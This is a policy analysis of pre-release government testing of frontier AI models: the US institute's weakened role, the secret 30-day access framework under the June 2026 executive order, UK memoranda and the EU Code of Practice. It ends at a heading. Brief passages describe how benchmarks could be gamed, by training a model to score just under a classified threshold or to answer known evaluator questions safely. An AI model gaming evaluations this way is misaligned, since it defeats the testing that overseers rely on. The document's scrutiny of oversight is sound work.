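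Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into networks could help criminals choose their tools, and models had become much better at this by mid-2026. But the halt on publishing covers all of the institute's model assessments, including general comparisons like the one it published on DeepSeek. It also weakens the agreements by reducing the pressure on developers to give generous access. Developers face no legal penalty for limiting access, so their main reason to be generous is that the institute might otherwise say publicly that it had only three days with the model, or that it never received a version without safeguards.

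### The testing task of October 2024

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, as far as companies cooperated. This deadline did not set how long the institute could spend testing each model. The memorandum also made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing.

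It is unclear whether these instructions still stand. According to Hindustan Times, a section on AI threats in a national security memorandum the White House published in June 2026 names security officials but not the institute. This suggests that the White House wants security agencies to take over part of the work, but omitting the institute from one section doesn't cancel its earlier instructions.

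The answer may not matter much in practice. The task of testing two models was a one-off that the institute has almost certainly completed. The role as main point of contact has a newer basis, since the May 2026 release says the institute holds it under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's direction. Lutnick or his successor could just as easily give the role to another office. Congress has not made the institute permanent in law, although some lawmakers had drafted bills to do so by May. In August five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make frontier model testing permanent, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026).

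### The institute's capacity to use its access

If the US institute completed 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. With $10 million a year, it could then have spent an average of roughly $400,000 on each evaluation, even if it spent money on nothing else. Transformer puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times that of the US institute, and its staff at more than three times the size. The Associated Press's figures imply that the UK budget is eight times as large.

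Transformer describes the US institute's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But Transformer also notes that recent public safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none. This may overstate the difference between the institutes, because findings from classified US work might never appear in such documents.

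The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the institute's acting director. A developer that wants to shorten a test or withhold a version of its model is therefore negotiating with an office whose head has another full-time job and no settled authority.

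OpenAI has argued for a stronger institute. In August it asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). It had also asked policymakers for more money for the institute. The company may think the institute is good at its job. It may also prefer a civilian tester that cannot delay a launch over security officials who might find a way to delay one.

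Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others think being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding.

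The critics have more evidence so far. The White House has removed a director and stopped the institute's reports. The Commerce Department also dropped explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August, according to a letter to Lutnick from Senator Ron Wyden (2026). The letter is mainly about official statistics such as the census, but it lists NIST among the bodies whose work the public relies on.

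The institute had little say over the export controls in its previous position, and it could still gain from having someone in the White House who reads its results. A larger budget would be some evidence that this is happening, though a published report that embarrassed a major developer would be stronger evidence.

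## What does the 30-day window in the June 2026 executive order mean?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. The access can last for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it before the public does. The agencies finished the detailed rules by August, but the White House has kept them secret, so outsiders can't check whether they add a minimum.

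### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order sets out the terms for early access. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up the scheme. They must consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. The order doesn't mention the US institute, whose agreements with developers are separate.

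Section 3(a) tells the agencies to develop a secret set of tests, which it calls a "classified benchmarking process", to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme.

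The same clause gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who consults other officials first. On a strict reading, this means only the choice of threshold. Lawyers at Skadden think it also covers the decision on whether each model meets the threshold (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). They are probably right, since someone has to make that decision and the order gives the job to nobody else.

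Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. Under it, developers "would be able to" do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" ahead of its planned release to trusted partners.
- Work with the government to choose those partners.

The phrase "would be able to" gives developers options but no duties. The access clause sets requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but these protect the developer from the government. It has no equivalent requirements to help testers, and doesn't specify which version or checkpoint they get, or whether they get reduced safeguards, reasoning text or weights. A developer could offer officials an ordinary chat window with every filter switched on and still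 comply with the order. It could also cite the intellectual property protections as a reason to withhold deeper access.

The access clause doesn't mention testing either. Officials could spend the whole period using the model to look for security flaws in the government's own software. That would be useful and would fit the rest of the order, which is mostly about cyber defence, but officials would learn little about what the model could do for a criminal who had got around its safeguards. The clause also doesn't provide for a report to the developer or specify what happens if officials find something alarming.

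Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" (official approval before release) for new models. This limit applies only to what agencies can do under section 3. The government keeps its powers under other laws, such as those it used to impose export controls on two Anthropic models in June.

Finally, section 5(c) stops anyone from using the order to claim a right in court, so developers can't legally enforce the 30-day maximum either. If officials were still using a model on day 31, the developer would have to rely on whatever agreement it had signed with them or, if it hosted the model itself, switch off their access.

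### Counting back from the partner release

Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. The table compares possible start dates for government access with the order's terms.

| Government access starts | Time before partner release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 90 days | Longer than the order provides for, though an earlier draft allowed it |
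| 30 January 2027 | 30 days | Fits the order; the longest window it provides for |
| 15 February 2027 | 14 days | Fits the order |
| 26 February 2027 | 3 days | Fits the order |
| 1 April 2027 | None | Doesn't fit, because the partners have had the model for a month |

Access from 30 January gives officials ten times as long as access from 26 February, but both are equally consistent with the order.

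The last row matters because much of the press described the window as ending at public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* referred to previews before models "are released to the public". Fortune made the same mistake and also described the "up to 30 days" as the time companies have to submit a model (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Others dropped the "up to", including The Next Web, which wrote that the framework gives the government "a 30-day preview window" (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A reader of these reports would expect the government to have the model from 1 April for a full month. Under the order's wording, access has to start before 1 March and could last three days.

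Even on the correct reading, the order leaves some practical questions open. The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer "plans" to release the model, which can change. If access starts on 30 January and the developer then postpones the partner release to 15 March, the government will have used its 30 days by 1 March. The order doesn't settle whether officials can keep working for the extra two weeks.

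It is also unclear whether time spent on the classified benchmark counts toward the 30 days. The access clause applies only to covered models, and someone has to run the benchmark to find out whether a model is covered. If that time counts and the NSA takes two weeks to decide, 16 days remain before the partners get the model. The benchmark could be run earlier, since the order lets developers ask about models "under development". But an unfinished model might score below the threshold and then rise above it after more training, and the order doesn't require anyone to test it again.

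A developer might also release the model straight to the public, without first giving it to trusted partners. The order doesn't mention this case. The sensible reading is that the window then ends at public release, because trusted partners would get the model that day too.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If the UK institute did qualify, giving it the model could count as the partner release that ends the American window. A developer could then have both governments test the model at the same time only if the framework allowed it.

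### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May 2026 but rejected it a few hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so after David Sacks, a technology investor and his former AI czar, raised concerns. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order Trump signed twelve days later set the limit at 30 days.

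CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* contrasts the new "up to" 30 days with a "90-day timeline" in earlier drafts. BGR describes the draft's figure as a maximum too. If BGR is right, the change lowered the maximum but, despite what CyberScoop's wording suggests, didn't take away any guaranteed time.

BGR also noted that the draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary, through NIST. This change gave the secretary a formal place in the process.

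Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer", because companies could take part without delaying their releases. If the government had 90 days of access to each finished model, a company that releases a new flagship model every three months would indeed be giving each one to its partners at about the time the next was ready.

However, both figures were maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a company could have given ten days under either. The difference between 90 and 30 matters only if companies feel pressure to give the full amount, which they may well do. Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting federal cybersecurity resources. Companies would then find it hard to refuse an official who asks for the full 30 days, and 90 days would have been a greater burden.

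Whether the 30-day window delays a release depends on which version of the model the developer hands over. Suppose the developer finishes the model on 30 January and could otherwise have released it to partners on 5 February. Giving the government the full 30 days with the finished version would delay that release by 24 days. If the developer hands over an earlier checkpoint while its staff finish the model, there may be no delay, but officials will have tested something different from what the partners receive. Sacks's argument works best in the second case. Levi and colleagues advise customers to prepare for possible delays, which suggests that they are thinking of the first.

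Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the change was only "a minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Trump had signed practically the same document, and that there was still a fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

A short maximum also makes it harder to follow up on late findings. If officials find signs of a dangerous ability in the fourth week, the order gives them no agreed way to ask for more time. The developer could still offer it, but would be under commercial pressure not to, and could say that the government had already had the maximum.

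### Which models count

Sacks also argued that the order would apply to few models. He wrote that everyone in the discussions he took part in agreed that it covered only "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not "incremental version numbers of existing models".

The order doesn't use the phrase "step-change", and its threshold in section 3(a) seems to depend on how capable a model is rather than how much better it is than the one before. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at a score of 70 and a company releases a model that scores 72, which is covered. A successor that scores 74 is also covered under the order's text, but exempt on Sacks's reading. With six two-point updates in a row, the company could go from 72 to 84 without making a step that Sacks would count.

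One reasonable argument for his approach is that the government has few people who can do this testing, and they would waste much of their time examining every small update. The agencies could make the two readings agree by raising the threshold after each big advance. But the threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so the public can't tell whether they have. The NSA's deputy director seems to want much broader coverage than Sacks described, saying in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

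Observers have also disagreed about who controls which models the order covers. CyberScoop wrote that companies have significant influence, while BGR read the order as letting the federal government set the standard. BGR's reading is closer to the text. Companies help design the framework and can ask for a decision on a model, but the NSA director makes that decision. Companies may have more influence in practice, because they can decline to take part if they dislike the threshold.

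### The secret framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, and Axios reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it. Only companies in the process would get the details. By 5 August members of Congress were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

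The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, and it classifies only the benchmarking. Asked about this, the official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" just because things were unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to Watson and Rinaldi's CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare.

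On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued them (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received a copy, found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

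The most recent account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny. It links to the government's letter of 30 October. After Protect Democracy narrowed its request, the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. Its index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The text appears to have stayed secret since then.

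The date supports the White House's claim that it met its deadline. The legal grounds for withholding the document are more surprising. The government cited three, including Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, although the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps a few lines describe the classified threshold, or perhaps somebody classified the document later. The government also cited Exemption 5, which protects internal government deliberations. That seems an odd fit for a finished set of rules that officials had reviewed with private companies, although a court would have to decide.

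Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But a spy would probably gain little from knowing whether testers get five days or thirty, or whether they receive a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The White House could publish those terms without revealing the benchmark.

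Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having rules for such an important technology that were both secret and voluntary. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that terms known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* points out that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies over limits they placed on the use of their technology.

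This worry predates the secrecy. When Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner praised the decision to put the NSA in charge of classified testing, but said he would watch for attempts to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the lack of a licensing regime but warned against using the order to punish companies. Conner goes further, calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

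Section 3(c) is a fair answer to Conner legally, since a company can release a model under the order without anyone's approval. It is a weaker answer in practice, because a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to ignore an official who asks it to wait. If the framework were public, people could at least compare such a request with the agreed terms.

### Who has joined, and whether anyone has used the window

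The government hasn't published a list of participants, and the NSA's deputy director didn't name them. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August, according to Forlini's sources, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google. The White House didn't announce any agreements afterwards. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the same six large companies as "taking part in the process". That may mean only that they have seen the rules, since a company can attend a briefing without promising to submit its next model.

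In the summer of 2026, developers gave the government several models before releasing them, but the framework wasn't finished yet. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both dates fall after the order but before 31 July, the date on the framework. Since developers were willing to share models without the framework, early access after August doesn't prove that a company was following it.

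The best evidence that the framework is in use is the allegation in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now". This is plausible, but it is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it doesn't establish when access to any model began or ended. Without those dates, nobody outside the process can tell how many days of access, if any, a developer has given the government under the framework.

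### A proposal for outside assessors

The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this because no outside expert can catch a mistake. For instance, if the benchmark missed a new kind of attack, a dangerous model could score below the threshold and the government would never ask for access to it.

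The proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres to assess the models, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, works similarly.

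These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. They are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pick the assessors and already gives them contracts, so a centre might hesitate to say that the NSA's benchmark was poor. Their review would still be better than none, especially if their disagreements went to officials outside the NSA.

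The federation accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That should shorten the preparations, but testing each model would still take time, and the window lasts at most 30 days. If an assessor took ten days and those days counted towards the window, officials would have at most 20 left. If a developer gave only three days' access, the window would be too short for the assessment. Starting the assessment before the window opens would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over the model earlier than the order provides for.

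The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, mainly so that people can judge whether the government and developers are choosing partners fairly. The criteria would also make the 30 days easier to count, because the window ends when the model is released to trusted partners. At present, a developer could give a model to a few large customers, call them beta testers, and argue that the partner release had not happened yet.

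## What do the UK's memoranda with developers provide?

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only the Google DeepMind memorandum mentions access to models. None of the three is legally binding, sets a minimum testing period or specifies a checkpoint. The UK institute also has separate working arrangements with developers, whose detailed terms are mostly private. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from the institute, and the UK had no legal right to demand access.

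### The published memoranda

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Main subjects | Public services | Use of AI in government and business; infrastructure | Public services, science and security |
| Words on testing or access | "continue their research collaboration" | "may include" a programme for sharing technical information | "priority technical access to its frontier models" |
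| Length of access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the memorandum itself lasts 36 months |
| Version and depth | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated beyond "technical" |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. One sentence covers Anthropic's continued work with the UK institute to study the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, work that Anthropic could do using models already on sale.

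The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a short section on security, under which the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute. This wording doesn't oblige OpenAI to expand it, and OpenAI could share technical information by providing a briefing rather than a model. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* treated the deal as part of a push to attract investment and bring AI tools into public services. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA* (2025) is about AI in communications networks, so a memorandum with an AI company doesn't necessarily involve testing its models.

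The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes further, because the company agrees to give the institute "priority" access to its frontier models. But the text doesn't mention release, and priority access needn't come before it. The memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest scientific tools, where the phrase seems to mean getting access earlier than most other users. If it means the same for the institute, the company could meet its commitment by providing a model on the day of its release.

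"Technical access" is also vague. It suggests more than an ordinary customer account, perhaps including reasoning text or a version with reduced safeguards, but the memorandum lists neither. The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it should run until about December 2028. That term does not determine how long the institute can test each model, which could be two days or two months.

The Google memorandum also says that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for government contracts. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but ministers will find it harder to use contracts to reward companies for generous access.

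### The working arrangements

The institute was testing models before any of these memoranda existed. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give UK researchers early access to their models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, according to Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), on the company's website.

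*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank CEPA, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having reached agreements with the institute and shared models for evaluation before deployment. Microsoft announced its UK and American agreements together in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the same testing work under both, but the UK agreement itself doesn't appear to be public.

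Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum in December 2025, this time on research. According to Isaac and Larter, the company will share "proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared data and ideas but not models, though the difference may be an accident of drafting. Even the company's wording doesn't clearly promise early access, because "proprietary" models include those already on sale. One joint project involves monitoring models' reasoning text. The institute would have to read some of that text, though it could perhaps use a released model.

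The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The latter probably includes some information about how companies train their models. Readers can't tell from these claims which checkpoints the institute receives, whether it gets versions with reduced safeguards, or how long it has them.

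Parliament has struggled to get more detail. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

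Ministers have good reason for some discretion, because naming a model under test could reveal an unannounced product to rivals and might make its developer slower to share the next one. But the MP had asked about models that were already public. A yes or no for each of the four companies would have revealed little of commercial value, and it would have told Parliament whether any of them had denied the institute access.

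### The White House request of September 2026

In early September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute didn't have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States did, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

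On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

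The American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet de Zoete's letter noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if the US government tests first, but the UK's testing time then depends on how quickly the Americans finish. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before its public release and the American review takes 30 days, the UK institute has ten days left. If the review takes all 40, the institute has no time to test before release, even though the developer never refused it access.

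Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access was restored after 17 days. That matches the gap between Politico's report and a Telegraph report on 11 October, so the interruption may have been longer. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter.

The interruption may also have been narrower than some reports implied. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US. The earlier reports, however, described a request to two companies. De Zoete wrote that the institute still had early access to some leading models, and ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

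On 12 October Narayan, who now attends cabinet as AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced that model in September, so the tests may have begun after people outside Google were already using it. Narayan had lobbied for the American change of policy, according to the Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

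The published memoranda gave ministers little to cite in this dispute, since those with Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention access to models. The Google memorandum would have been more useful if the White House had made the same request of Google. But Google could still have argued that giving the institute a model after an American review counted as "priority" access, because the institute would get it before almost everyone else.

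### Why the UK has no right of access

The institute can't demand a model because Parliament has never given it that power. Ministers could set up a research team and hire its staff without a new law, but they generally need one to make a private company hand over its property. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, described the institute's work as rooted in partnerships with companies.

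The governing Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government's September 2026 update on AI still didn't list a frontier AI bill. In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. Such a bill could regulate many uses of AI without giving the institute access to unreleased models, so a government that accepted the committee's advice would still have to decide whether to include a right to test.

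Ministers haven't settled how ambitious the rules should be. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The government's main legislative plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with matters such as reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

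ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, who saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. Her criticism seems fair about testing, because a reporting duty would help the government learn from accidents but wouldn't let it examine a model before release.

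In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for him because the Factory Act of that year let inspectors enter a working mill without the owner's consent, while the AI institute has the expertise but needs the developer's permission.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing a letter in which the institute also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

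His proposals still relied on companies' consent. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. One of its principles would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Governments have yet to negotiate the text that would determine whether these checks include access before release, and for how long.

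### The argument over voluntary cooperation

De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test leading models. The best argument for his approach is that trust can lead developers to share information that would be hard to specify in a law. A statute could require a developer to provide a model for 20 days, but it could hardly make the developer's engineers explain on the phone why a test had failed, or mention an unusual training method that the testers hadn't known to ask about.

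As in the US, companies get expert testing in return. The institute has £66 million a year and priority access to large public computers, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that its testing had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". A company that expects a useful list of faults has a reason to share a model early, while there is still time to fix them, but one that expects a fine may prefer to wait until the model is polished and respond through its lawyers.

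CEPA partly credits the institute's hiring from leading AI companies, which helped those companies trust it. Google DeepMind's decision to extend its partnership from testing to research after two years fits this account.

However, this evidence doesn't settle whether a legal duty would make access worse. Parliament could require a basic level of access and leave companies free to offer more. Some developers might do only what the law required, but they would still benefit from having their models' faults found before criminals found them. A minimum would matter most for a developer that now offers no access, since the law couldn't reduce its cooperation.

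Critics of the voluntary approach worry that depending on developers for access could make the institute less willing to criticise them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model may hesitate to publish a harsh report on the current one, or to complain that it had only four days to test it. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a toned-down report would look much like a report on a safe model.

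The institute still seems willing to say unwelcome things. De Zoete told Parliament that it did not have Mythos 5.1, and the letter to Burnham was blunt about the limits of current safety techniques. But the letter was about the industry in general. If the institute publicly called one company's flagship model unsafe a week before launch, that would strain its relationship with that company much more.

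The White House's request is weaker evidence that the UK needs a law than it might seem, because an American company caught between a British statute and its own government might have delayed its UK launch. A legal right would still have strengthened the UK's position, since the White House would have been asking companies to break an ally's law rather than to postpone voluntary cooperation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for British firms that test AI, so that the national accreditation service could certify those firms. They also want it to keep developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. This work would continue even if a developer or the White House cut off access again. But it would be a poor substitute for testing unreleased models, since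 a certified firm, like the institute, would need the developer's permission to test one.

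## What do the EU Code of Practice and AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission can fine those that don't. Developers that sign the more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice promise, with two exceptions, to have outside evaluators of their choice test a new model before releasing it in the EU. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of enough testing time. The Commission's AI Office can separately demand access to a model, but the rules don't guarantee the office any testing time before release.

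### How the Code relates to the Act

The Act places extra duties on the developers, or "providers", of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones on record, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce those risks, and the Code describes in practical terms how to do that.

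Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which was published on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the terms on testing and is relevant only to the few companies with models advanced enough to fall under Article 55 of the AI Act.

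Any provider of general-purpose AI models may sign the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could carry out every measure and still, in principle, be fined.

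A company that doesn't sign the Code isn't bound by its terms on outside evaluators, so it could rely on in-house tests alone. It would then have to persuade the Commission that those tests were enough to meet its duties under the Act, and officials would probably compare them with what signatories do.

### Who has signed

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026:

- Developers of leading general-purpose models and large technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
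- Others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but it has accepted the same testing terms as OpenAI or Google.

Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list of signatories. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing. A delay in updating the list is unlikely to explain a large company's absence more than a year after the Code came out, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

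### What signatories owe outside evaluators

Signatories to the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market. As part of the assessment, they must test the model themselves and ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" also test it. This is much firmer than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only consider outside results "as appropriate".

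The Code's deadline for outside tests is based on when a model is released in the EU. If a developer launched a model in the United States in May and in the EU in July, outside tests in June would still be on time.

To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The developer can presumably still pay for the work, but a small firm earning most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition. The evaluator also needs expertise in the relevant risk, proper information security, and an agreement to protect trade secrets if it will see any.

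These conditions don't rule out a government body. If the UK institute tested a model before its European release, the developer could probably count that test. But the Code doesn't require developers to use a government tester, and a private firm with the right skills would also qualify.

Developers owe the evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Samwald and colleagues specify most of these in an appendix that covers in-house and outside teams alike:

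- Computing power: enough for long test runs, for running tests in parallel and for repeating them.
- Engineering support: enough to find and fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.
- Information: the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.

Developers must not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model or its answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a developer could learn which questions evaluators ask and train the model to answer those safely, without making its answers to similar questions safer.

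### The 20 business days

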